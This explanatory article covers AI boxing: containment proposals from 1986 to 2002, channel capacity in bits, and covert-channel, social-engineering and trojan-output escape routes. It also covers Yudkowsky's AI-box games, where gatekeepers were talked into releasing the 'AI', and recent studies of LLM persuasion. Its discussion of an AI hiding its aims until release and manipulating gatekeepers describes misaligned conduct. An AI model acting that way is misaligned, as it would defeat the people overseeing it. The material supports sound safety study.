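# Limited-access interfaces for early AI systems: restricting what an AI can send and receive

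## What does it mean to limit what an AI can send and receive?

An AI box is an isolated computer system that runs an artificial intelligence and restricts its contact with the outside world. An AI that nobody can consult would be useless, so the makers of a boxed AI leave it a few guarded channels for receiving and sending information. These channels make up its limited-access interface.

The practice is called boxing, containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. "Confinement" is a term from computer security. Lampson used it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) to describe the problem of a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. An AI box poses the same problem, but the program is harder to confine because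 it may be cleverer than the people guarding it.

People who took up the idea around 2000 had superintelligence in mind. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, which matter a good deal when the AI's only open channel leads to a person. Writers of the time also used the looser term "transhuman AI" for anything above human level.

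Boxing an AI, or limiting what it can send and receive, restricts what it can do without changing its goals. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong divides the ways of controlling an AI into capability control, which restricts its means of acting; motivational control, which shapes its goals; and checks designed to catch it misbehaving. Boxing is the most basic form of capability control. It is appealing because it should work even if the developers have got the AI's goals wrong.

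### A sealed computer and one terminal

An AI with limited access might run on a computer in a locked room, with no network cable or wireless card and no control over machinery such as robot arms, printers or laboratory equipment. One operator types questions at its only text terminal, reads the answers and decides what to do about them. Apart from whatever its makers loaded beforehand, the AI learns about the world only from what the operator types, and it acts on the world only through the words it displays.

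In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described much the same arrangement, in which the AI would stay on sealed hardware with "one communications channel with the original programmers" until they were convinced that it was safe. He thought the plan would fail, and wrote a short dialogue in which an imaginary opponent proposes it.

Other designs rely on much heavier physical barriers. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) places the operator in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuum between the layers and a Faraday cage (a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves) around the outside. The operator can see the screen but cannot reach the computer. A large company could afford to build this. Armstrong's version has a concrete bunker and, optionally, high explosives. He prefers crude barriers to ingenious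 ones because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but, without limbs, could not break down a wall.

The person at the terminal is a gatekeeper if they also have the power to release the AI by giving it full access to the outside world. The operator and gatekeeper roles can be separate, as when a laboratory lets a dozen people question the AI but has a committee decide whether to release it. In the simplest case, one person does both jobs, as in the role-play tests that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which he played the AI.

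An oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. According to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom was the first to suggest the name. Armstrong contrasts the oracle with two less restricted designs, a "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on goals of its own. Writers often treat "box" and "oracle" as the same thing, but "box" refers to an AI's physical confinement and "oracle" to its job. A boxed AI could in principle hold long conversations and raise subjects nobody had asked about, and an engineer could connect a question-answering system to the internet. Armstrong combines the two ideas in his oracle, a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text.

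### Sending and receiving

An output restriction limits what the AI can send. Its makers might remove its robot arm, or allow it to send only text, only short text, or only a choice from a fixed list of answers. An input restriction limits what the AI can learn or observe. Its makers might withhold cameras and microphones, keep it off the internet, leave recent history out of its training data, or tell it nothing about themselves.

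By restricting an AI's outputs, its makers hope to keep it from doing harm with what it knows, and by restricting its inputs, to keep it from knowing enough to plan the harm. For example, they might withhold information about who its operator is and what that operator would like to hear.

An AI's output can be tightly restricted while its input is not, or the reverse. Engineers could load a machine with a whole national library but let it answer only yes or no. They could also give a machine only the axioms of geometry and let it print proofs of any length, in which case it would have had little chance to learn that there are people, or a building around it. A proposal to "limit the AI's access" could mean either kind of restriction, so a reader has to check which.

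Real connections also tend to run both ways. Yudkowsky's rules for the role-play tests mention an internet link that gives the AI "input-only access" but still lets it request web pages of its choosing. That link is also an output channel, because a computer has to send a request to fetch a page, and the wording of the request can carry a message. He considered it obvious that a real AI could use such a link to escape. Sending output also brings information back, because each time the operator types a follow-up question, the AI learns something about how the operator took its answer.

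### Counting in bits

Communication theory has more exact terms than "short" and "narrow". In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the engineer Claude Shannon treated a message as one selected from a set of possible messages. The amount of information it carries depends on how many other messages the sender could have sent. Shannon defined a channel as the medium that carries the signal from transmitter to receiver, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light. Discussions of AI boxes use the word more broadly, for any path by which information enters or leaves the box, intended or not.

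The unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two options. A yes/no answer carries 1 bit. Two such answers can come out in four ways (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes, no-no), and each further answer doubles the count, so *n* bits single out one message among 2^*n*. Conversely, picking one message from *M* equally likely ones takes log₂ *M* bits. Shannon preferred the logarithm to the raw count partly because it matches intuition. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and they do when measured in bits, even though the number of possible patterns is squared.

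Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, messages. This is why a player of twenty questions who could halve the remaining possibilities with each question would find one object among a million.

Yudkowsky's tests lasted at least two hours at a text terminal. A person typing at 40 words a minute, an ordinary speed, would produce 4,800 words in two hours. At five letters and a space per word, that is 28,800 characters. Computers commonly store each character of English text in 8 bits, so the session comes to 230,400 bits.

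| What the AI may send | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One answer: yes, no or undetermined | 3 | about 1.6 |
| One decimal digit | 10 | about 3.3 |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Two hours of typing at 40 words a minute | a number with more than 69,000 digits | 230,400 |

The figure in the last row is somewhat high. Eight bits is the space a character takes up in storage, and English text carries less information than that because much of it is predictable. As Shannon noted, E occurs more often than Q, and TH more often than XP. The teletype machines he used as an example had 32 symbols, or 5 bits each, which would reduce the session to 144,000 bits. Even at one bit per character, it would come to 28,800 bits, which is 1,440 times as much as the twenty answers. But a computer can type faster than a person, and the limit is then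 how fast the operator reads. At 240 words a minute, the operator would read six times as much text in the same two hours, or nearly 1.4 million bits at eight bits per character.

Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries in a given time. (Radio engineers also use the word for a range of frequencies.) The typed session carries 32 bits a second, while twenty yes/no answers spread over the same two hours would carry one bit every six minutes. Shannon called the upper limit capacity, and noted that a channel may run below it because the actual rate depends on the source. Capacity is the safer figure for designing a box, because the designer can fix the number of bits the terminal is able to pass but can't control how cleverly the AI uses them.

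An information bottleneck, in the everyday sense, is a place where somebody deliberately keeps the flow of information small. Machine-learning researchers usually use the phrase to mean the method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) named in *The information bottleneck method*. It is a mathematical procedure for compressing one signal while keeping as much as possible of what it reveals about another, such as compressing a recording of speech while keeping the words. This method has no particular connection with confining an AI.

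Bits measure how many messages were possible, but not how much depends on the one that arrives. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A "yes" carries one bit whether it answers a question about tomorrow's weather or about whether to launch a missile.

### Three ways to reach the world from inside a box

A boxed AI could still affect the world through a path that nobody intended. Lampson's paper gives the classic description of such paths, called covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". In his example, a program varies how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same machine detects the changes in speed and decodes them as a signal. Such a channel may be very slow, but limiting the terminal does not affect it, because it is not one of the outputs the designer listed.

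An AI could also act through the person who reads its messages. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means getting past a system's defences by influencing people instead of machines. The obvious target is the gatekeeper, but influencing anyone who can get to the screen might be enough. Yudkowsky mentions a night janitor with a mobile phone, who might be able to release the AI despite having no authority to do so.

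LessWrong's entry on AI boxing lists only two challenges: preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from talking its way out. A third route is through people who act on answers that look correct. Someone asks for the design of a drug or a machine, the design passes whatever tests the experts can think of, and they build it. If it has an effect they did not foresee, the AI has changed the world by sending only the answer they asked for. Yudkowsky's rules separated this route from the one he was testing. A gatekeeper who accepted a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device had not lost the game, even if a real AI could plainly have used the device to get free, because the gatekeeper had not agreed to let it out.

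## What did the early proposals say, and why did they seem promising?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The people who made the early proposals for confining an AI did not want to depend on its docility.

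### From sealed laboratories to sealed minds

The engineer Eric Drexler made an early proposal of this kind in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology. His main subject was the assembler, an imagined molecular machine that could build things atom by atom, including copies of itself. An assembler that got loose might cause a catastrophe, so he wanted researchers to work in sealed assembler laboratories, where information could pass in and out but assemblers and anything they built could not.

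A micron-sized device (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) looks easy to seal in. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a centimetre-thick wall around such a device to a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity would be enough to incinerate the device. Researchers could also try out ideas inside a sealed laboratory without first asking a committee.

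According to Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Drexler expected superhuman machines to arrive soon and to threaten the human status quo. But he argued that people could constrain the machines with rules or physical confinement, and then safely examine and use their results.

The idea does not carry over neatly from molecular assemblers to AI. In the assembler laboratory, the danger is a physical object that a wall can stop, and the information that comes out is comparatively harmless. With a superhuman AI, the information may itself be dangerous, and a wall offers no protection against output that the designers let through on purpose. The safety of Drexler's scheme then depends on someone examining each result and being able to tell whether it is safe to use.

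### Five years in 158 seconds

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented his paper at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, so he saw confinement as a practical question. He thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that readers in that position, given some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set them free.

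Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the masters can think for five years while they live through 158 seconds. The same ratio suggests how slow a conversation at the terminal would seem to such a mind.

| Time for the keepers | Time for a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|
| A quarter of a second (one character typed at 40 words a minute) | about 3 days |
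| 1 minute | about 1.9 years |
| 158 seconds | 5 years |
| 2 hours | about 228 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

Limiting the bandwidth does nothing about this. If the terminal passes text only at ordinary typing speed, the AI has about three days to choose each letter.

The figure of a million was only an illustration. A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, and a good desktop processor of the late 1990s ran at about 200 million cycles a second, which also gives a ratio of about a million. But one processor cycle does very little, so this ratio doesn't measure how fast a machine would think.

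Vinge's prisoner would receive very little new information. Five years for the prisoner last 158 seconds for a master, who could send only about 105 words in that time when typing at 40 words a minute. The prisoner can plan with roughly a paragraph of new information because Vinge asks readers to imagine themselves in that position, and they already know what houses, locks and people are like. How much of this an AI would know depends on what its makers had told it. The keepers might also run the machine more slowly, though Vinge expected competition to favour whoever accepted fewer limits.

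He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. A mind as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs would be "strong superhumanity", and he found it hard to say what that would be like. The prisoner in the house is an example of the weak kind, which he considered the milder case. The example still relies on intuition, because he described no specific advice that would set the prisoner free.

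In his revised version for a magazine, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner no longer offers helpful advice and simply finds "a way to escape". The original wording is more useful because it places the danger in the advice itself, which is what the keepers want from the machine. Someone else developed that point much further five years later.

### Atkins's vault

In December 1998 the subject came up on the Extropians mailing list, whose members expected technology to transform human life and mostly looked forward to it. Several of them thought a superintelligent AI would break out of any containment. Brian Atkins, who helped Yudkowsky start the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, found this a little far-fetched and offered a case for the others to refute.

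Atkins imagined a large corporation that wants a "slave" superintelligence to help it bring down its rivals. It builds a facility with no connection to the internet or any other computer, keeps the machine in a physically secure room, and imposes very strict procedures on the people who deal with it. He expected this to hold the AI, barring "wild physics discoveries" or the kind of event that happens on television.

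These few lines already include the air gap (the absence of any network connection), the locked room and the rules for staff. Yudkowsky replied with four objections. The AI might get past the barrier by exploiting flaws in the software, manipulating the people, or using physical effects that the designers had overlooked. Running it inside so much protection would also take extra processing power.

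Billy Brown (1998), in a message headed *Singularity: AI Morality*, agreed with them and asked what the corporation would do with the AI if the vault held. The corporation might have the AI write programs that no human can understand and run them on computers outside, build machines to the AI's design that nobody understands, or follow its advice on social, political and economic problems. Each of these gives the AI an influence on the world that the vault was meant to prevent. He concluded that with a superintelligence, "anything that comes out of that vault is going to be a trap", one that could free the AI, destroy its makers, or do both.

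This is hard to answer because Atkins's corporation built the AI to beat its competitors, and it can't do that without using the AI's plans outside the room. Each step towards making the AI useful therefore gives up some safety.

Still, "anything" is too strong. Brown's programs and machines are dangerous because nobody can examine them, but Drexler was counting on results that people could examine, and such results exist. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take an enormous search, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying them together. By contrast, the only full test of a plan to ruin a rival company is to carry it out. How much a boxed AI can safely do for its owners therefore depends a great deal on what they ask it for.

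### Containment as laboratory practice

Atkins was arguing for the sake of discussion. Eugene Leitl, who took part in the 2002 mailing-list debates, was a more committed advocate. He treated containment much as a microbiologist would, as a routine for handling dangerous experiments. When another member asked for the list of protective measures Leitl had offered to supply, Leitl (2002) began his reply, *Revolting AI*, with evolutionary algorithms. These generate many variants of a program, keep the ones that score best on some test, and vary those again. The researchers choose the test, but nobody writes the winning program, and perhaps nobody understands it.

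He wanted no such experiments on AI unless the equipment was air-gapped and the staff followed a standard containment procedure, which they would keep revising. They also had to wipe the components before reconnecting them or reusing them elsewhere, which meant at least powering them down and erasing their whole state. This rule covers what happens to the hardware after the experiment, which Atkins's vault leaves open. A disk returned to the general store could take part of the AI out with it.

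Leitl also said that, for the time being, researchers should not make an AI "any smarter than a chimp or a dog". This limit makes more sense if the box is meant for accidents in early research, when a program might turn out somewhat more capable than its developers intended, than if it is meant to hold a superintelligence.

Most of his other measures applied to the world outside the laboratory. He wanted secure network protocols, bounties for people who found ways to break them, and automatic traffic analysis so the network could respond to attacks. In June, list member Rafal Smigrodzki asked him how many policemen and soldiers it would take to hold back research on superintelligent AI. The delay was to last until people could copy human minds into computers, known as uploading. Both men hoped this would put humans in a better position to protect themselves. *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI* (Leitl,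 2002) proposed making software vendors liable for insecure products, breaking up monopolies, and building the means to partition the network, with separate circuitry for shutting parts of it down. "Dangerous research" was to proceed only "under strict rules of containment".

Partitioning the network into well-secured compartments gives a box a second line of defence. An AI that escaped from a laboratory in 2002 would presumably have wanted more computers to run on, and it would have found fewer of them in such a network. Leitl gave this as his reason, saying that secure networks would reduce the resources available for an AI to build itself up. On this view, the laboratory can be imperfect as long as escapes are rare and do limited damage.

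The programme included tracking competent AI researchers, their publications and their hardware purchases. He expected much of it to be unpopular and said that he disliked half of it himself. But without something like it, containment would bind only the researchers who volunteered for it. He thought it wildly optimistic to think that a lone individual could build a superintelligence and leave no traces, and he put the risk at about the same level as that of a lone bioterrorist killing on a vast scale.

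In March he wrote that the measures gave "no absolute security" but would reduce the risk during a "high vulnerability window", which he expected to open soon and, if people took his advice, to close soon. He did not promise in either message that containment would work, but his opponents were usually answering the stronger claim that a sufficiently good box would hold any AI for as long as its makers liked.

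### How does an AI come to be in a box?

By July 2002, the plan to keep an AI on sealed hardware with a single channel was so well known that Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, presented it as a dialogue and asked readers whether it sounded familiar. When the imaginary proponent is asked whether the AI might persuade someone to let it out, he answers that a person can always just say no. Yudkowsky had already tested this answer in role-play with two members of the mailing lists.

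Colin Hales (2002), in a reply to *AI-Box Experiments*, doubted that a boxed AI would ever talk its jailer into releasing it. To do so, the AI would need a fine understanding of what people believe and how they behave, and he did not see how it could get that from inside a box. It would be like learning the piano by correspondence with no keyboard, ears or fingers. If its makers instead loaded that understanding from an AI that had grown up outside, the boxed AI would be a copy of one that was already free.

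Hales meant this as a reason to dismiss the whole scenario, but an advocate of boxing could have used it too. If an understanding of people comes only from living among them, an AI that has always been isolated would be poor at manipulating them, and the gatekeeper would be safer than the critics supposed. But such an AI would also give poor advice on anything to do with people.

Yudkowsky replied to Hales that he mostly agreed, but that others would defend different versions of the box. Some would expand it to a sealed laboratory, where an AI could have some kind of body and a range of experiences without contact with the outside world. Others would let the AI learn outside the box and confine it afterwards. He thought the choice between these versions wouldn't matter if he could show that humans couldn't keep the AI in.

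The second version is weaker than it may look, because an AI trained without these limits has already had a chance to do harm. Limiting its access afterwards protects people only from what it becomes later. That could still be worth doing if its makers are about to increase its abilities, since that is when they would know least about it.

### The case for boxing

None of the advocates wrote the argument out in full. Assembled from Atkins's vault, Leitl's lists and the proposal that Yudkowsky summarised, it goes roughly like this:

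1. When a new kind of AI first runs, its makers have no reliable way of checking what it will try to do.
2. They can learn something about this by watching how it behaves.
3. An AI with no network, no machinery and one guarded channel has far fewer means of doing harm than an AI at large.
4. The makers can always release a boxed AI later, but they may not be able to recapture one that they have released.

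So they should run the AI in a box first, and let it out only when they have enough evidence that it is safe.

Much of the argument's appeal is that engineers could act on it at once, using locks, cables and procedures they already understood, whereas in 2002 nobody knew how to write a good goal for an AI in code. The argument also gives the makers a reason for caution even if they think the AI is probably harmless, since a mistaken delay loses them some time, while a mistaken release might be catastrophic.

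Hospitals and ports use the same reasoning for quarantine. They can ask travellers to wait without proof that they are ill, because a short wait does much less harm than an epidemic. But quarantine works because doctors know roughly how long a disease takes to show itself, and because a disease doesn't change its behaviour in response to being quarantined. The makers of a boxed AI may have neither advantage, since they have no incubation period to go by and an AI that wants to get out has a reason to behave well until it is released.

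How much this matters depends on how well the AI can hide what it wants. Let *p* be the chance, before the trial, that an AI is dangerous, and *q* the chance that a dangerous AI would behave well throughout the trial. Assume that a safe AI always behaves well. After a clean trial, the chance that the AI is dangerous is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). Suppose the makers start with *p* at 50%. If a dangerous AI has a 90% chance of giving itself away, *q* is 0.1 and a clean trial lowers the chance that the AI is dangerous to about 9%. If it has only a 10% chance of giving itself away, a clean trial lowers that chance only to about 47%.

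A chimpanzee does not conceal a plan for months, and a program at that level probably would not either. Observing an AI below the human level is therefore informative, and the gatekeeper has an advantage over it. Both benefits shrink as the AI improves.

The critics accepted much of this. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue grants that a sealed box "might work" for a "dumber-than-human" AI, and objects only to relying on it for a transhuman one. Brown allowed that people might get something useful even out of a "transhuman" AI, by which he meant one above human level but short of superintelligence. Vinge made no concession, but his argument applies only to a mind that is superhuman in speed or in kind.

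The two sides were closer than the tone of their messages suggests. An advocate who wanted boxes for early, limited systems and a critic who thought that no box would hold a superintelligence could both be right. In practice, they disagreed about how long the early stage would last and whether anyone would notice when it ended. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected an AI that could rewrite its own code to improve "enormously past the human level", and very quickly by human standards. If he was right, a laboratory might seal up an AI about as intelligent as a dog and soon find that it was holding one far more intelligent than a human. Leitl's ceiling on intelligence was meant to prevent this, but to enforce it researchers would have to measure an AI's abilities reliably and stop it from improving between measurements.

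### "You've already lost"

*Creating Friendly AI* also raises an objection that would apply even to a box that worked. Its subject is how to build an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, which Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI. He thought designers who began with ways to restrain the AI had started in the wrong place, because they were treating it as an enemy.

He traced this "adversarial attitude" to human evolution. Our ancestors lived in groups where status decided who got food and mates, so we inherited emotions that lead us to notice exploitation, resent it and overthrow the chief when we can. We then expect the same of anything we hold captive. But these emotions are complicated adaptations, and they would not appear in an AI's source code unless somebody put them there or reproduced the conditions that had shaped them. An AI whose design had gone wrong might well do things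 that people would consider hostile, but it would not do them out of resentment.

He argued that a designer with the adversarial attitude ends up "layering safeguards on safeguards" against events that could happen only long after the AI had begun to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote, so the effort should go into what the AI wants. For example, someone who decides to cross a street doesn't need a further rule against paving it over, or against spending the rest of their life going back and forth, because their decision comes from understanding the point of crossing. He wanted an AI's decisions to come from the same kind of understanding, and he thought that programmers would need a sympathy with the AI that the adversarial attitude rules out.

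However, boxing does not depend on the psychology he was criticising. He distinguished two ways a wish can go wrong. In the "diabolic" kind, the one who grants the wish twists it on purpose. In the "golemic" kind, named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, the servant misunderstands its master and digs a ditch ten miles long. A box can limit the harm from a golemic failure, and is arguably better suited to this kind than to the diabolic kind, because a machine that has merely misunderstood its instructions may not be trying to get out.

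Yudkowsky supported some precautions. His design included layered detection of mistakes and a hardware "flight recorder", and he expected programmers to remain professionally paranoid even when all the evidence was good. But he asked them not to rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such solutions "might function very well in the short term", he wrote, but would fail utterly in the long term. He also considered it "conservative" to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. An engineer can accept all of this as a rule for designing the AI's goals and still confine the finished machine. Drexler, who had suggested confinement 15 years earlier, contributed a sentence of praise to the front of the book.

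The objection is stronger against people who would use the box instead of working on the AI's goals. Atkins's corporation, for example, wants a slave and doesn't care whether the slave shares anyone's values, so the box is its only safeguard. A laboratory that trusts its box may also accept an AI that it would otherwise have thought too dangerous to build.

The value of a box as an extra precaution depends on how often it would hold when the designers have got the AI's goals wrong. Suppose they get the goals wrong one time in ten. A box that then holds half the time cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, which is well worth the expense of building it. If it holds one time in a hundred, the risk falls only to 9.9%, and the designers would cancel the gain by being even slightly less careful about the goals. A box would probably hold more than half the time against a system with the abilities of a chimpanzee,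 but Yudkowsky would have thought even one time in a hundred too high for a superintelligence.

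## Can a person at a text terminal be talked into releasing the AI?

The reliability of a box depends partly on its gatekeeper, who can release the AI even if every technical restriction works. Some people who favoured boxing were sure they could always say no, and Yudkowsky told the mailing list in July 2002 that he ran his role-play tests to show they were wrong.

### The game and its rules

Yudkowsky played the AI and talked with the gatekeeper in a private chat channel for at least two hours. He would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both men let the AI out. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that the game with McFadzean took about four hours. The AI player may continue past the two-hour minimum for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen.

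The players in these two games had agreed on only two rules, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game, and said he had followed those for the AI player in both games. The AI player may lie and ignore the normal ethics of argument, but can't offer or threaten anything outside the game, such as a payment of $100 for letting the AI out. The gatekeeper must also release the AI voluntarily, so being tricked into typing the words that release it doesn't count.

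The gatekeeper may resist with good arguments, bad arguments or none, may drop out of character, and has the final say in disputes about the rules. When a list member objected that the AI player could lie about following the rules, Yudkowsky pointed out that the gatekeeper has to send the message announcing the release. An AI player who cheats still needs the gatekeeper's consent to win.

Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper can't turn away from the terminal and listen to music for two hours, or threaten to destroy the hardware as soon as the AI asks for its freedom. They can't consult friends or insist that the AI convince a committee. If they ask for a week to think it over, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. If they inspect the AI's source code or test a cure it has offered, the AI player decides what they find.

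A real laboratory could take most of these precautions. Yudkowsky excluded them because he was testing the narrower claim that a person with sole power to release the AI, who was firmly decided against it, could not be persuaded to do so.

### Who has won and lost

Yudkowsky's page lists only the games with Russell and McFadzean, but he later played three more. According to *AI-box experiment*, a critical wiki entry on the tests, people had begun offering him stakes of up to $5,000. He won the first of the three games, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In all, three of his five gatekeepers released the AI.

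Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who held out, said he had treated the release as a serious question throughout, but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". The gatekeeper who released the AI in that round later said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a real reason outside the game to resist, and still thought boxing took few resources and was potentially useful.

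Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. One pseudonymous player reported three wins and three losses at the end of 2013, although that player's successive updates add up to at least four wins. Some later gatekeepers did not hold the belief that the game was designed to test. For example, one who lost had been certain from the start that a real superintelligence could get out.

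In the best-documented case, the players published a log of their two-and-a-half-hour game, with a missing stretch reconstructed from memory. Before the game, the gatekeeper put the AI player's chance of winning at 0% because he meant to keep the AI in by any means, but he ended up letting it out. A gatekeeper's confidence is evidently a poor guide to what they will do, at least in a game.

### What the games are worth as evidence

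Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. By the time he wrote the rules, his policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and said they could not imagine how it might persuade them. That was a sensible way to test the claim, but such people had thought about superintelligence far more than most, and may have found it easier to take a pretend one seriously.

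The strength of the evidence also depends on the conclusion being drawn. "Nothing could persuade me" is a claim about every possible conversation, so one release under the game's conditions is enough to disprove it. One release doesn't show that most gatekeepers would give in, or that any would at a real terminal, where much more than a bet would be at stake. The AI player's two losses are weak evidence that a person could resist a superintelligence, which might succeed where a clever human failed. They do show that a person can hold out for hours against an opponent who is trying hard.

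The results are harder to judge because the conversations are secret. When someone asked to see them, Yudkowsky refused because he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that it wouldn't have convinced them. He thought they would find it harder to believe they were immune if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer).

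He had a point, because an argument that moved a gatekeeper after two hours of conversation might well look feeble on the page, and a reader who laughed at it could still be vulnerable to it. But secrecy also stops sceptics from checking what they would most like to know, the gatekeeper's reason for letting the AI out. The AI player may have convinced them, or they may have hoped that a surprising result would make people take the dangers of AI seriously. A gatekeeper at a real terminal would not have that second motive. A reader of a later game suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and answer a few set questions about it, such as whether the AI player had paid a bribe.

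Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the mailing list, wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they let the AI out. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons for keeping the AI in. If the gatekeeper then gave way, the result would be more impressive. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it the next time he set up a game. Public questioning would establish the gatekeeper's initial position while keeping the game's conversation secret. It would also put the gatekeeper's reputation at risk, making the game more like the real job.

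Colin Hales had doubted that an AI could learn to understand people from inside a box, and Yudkowsky's partial agreement did not persuade him. In a second message, Hales called the scenario "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation". He thought isolation would make an AI more dangerous, because it would learn from being deprived. He wanted the AI out of the box from its first day, so that it could learn to be nice from people who were nice to it, and he accepted that everyone would die if this failed.

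Language models have since weakened one part of his case. They have learned enough from written text to persuade people without ever having lived among them. But they had access to an enormous amount of human writing, which is very different from the sensory lock-up he described.

The wiki entry questions whether intelligence helps with persuasion at all. People cling to beliefs despite overwhelming arguments, and a wide gap in intellect can make persuasion harder, as when an adult tries to convince a two-year-old that they don't want a cookie. The example is only partly reassuring, because parents do often get their way with two-year-olds. But that is largely because they control the food, while a boxed AI controls only its words.

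### How far do chatbots move people?

Yudkowsky had to play the AI himself because no machine in 2002 could hold such a conversation. Researchers can now test directly how well AI systems persuade people, and they have usually done so on political questions.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. That increase would turn a 50% chance into nearly 65%. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was small enough to be due to chance.

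A much larger set of experiments found little benefit from personal information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100, talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation. Giving models personal information about the participants added less than half a point on average.

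Neither result shows how an AI compares with people who are good at persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) offers only limited evidence on this. It reports that all four chatbots it tested shifted views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did, but the video lasted a minute at most and the advocate could not reply to viewers.

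Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the humans a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

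| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, which used real money, people could donate from a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised funds for Save the Children increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

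In the 2002 games, a human played the AI and was assumed to be less persuasive than a real one would be. AI systems are now more persuasive over text, on ordinary political questions, than the human experts they were tested against.

### From a changed opinion to an open box

Persuading someone to view a housing policy more favorably is still very different from persuading a guard to break a rule. The participants in these experiments had no rule to follow and faced no penalty for changing their minds. Most had probably never resolved to keep their opinion.

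People's actions also did not simply follow their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and there was no significant correlation between the two effects. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among those who did not.

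This is mildly good news for boxing. A gatekeeper who believes that the AI should stay where it is resembles the people whose opinions moved more than their behaviour did. Even if the AI changed the gatekeeper's mind, the gatekeeper might still not act on it. A gatekeeper who already feels sorry for the AI is more like the supporters who needed only a push, so a laboratory should be careful about whom it appoints. However, signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for a decision as serious as releasing an AI.

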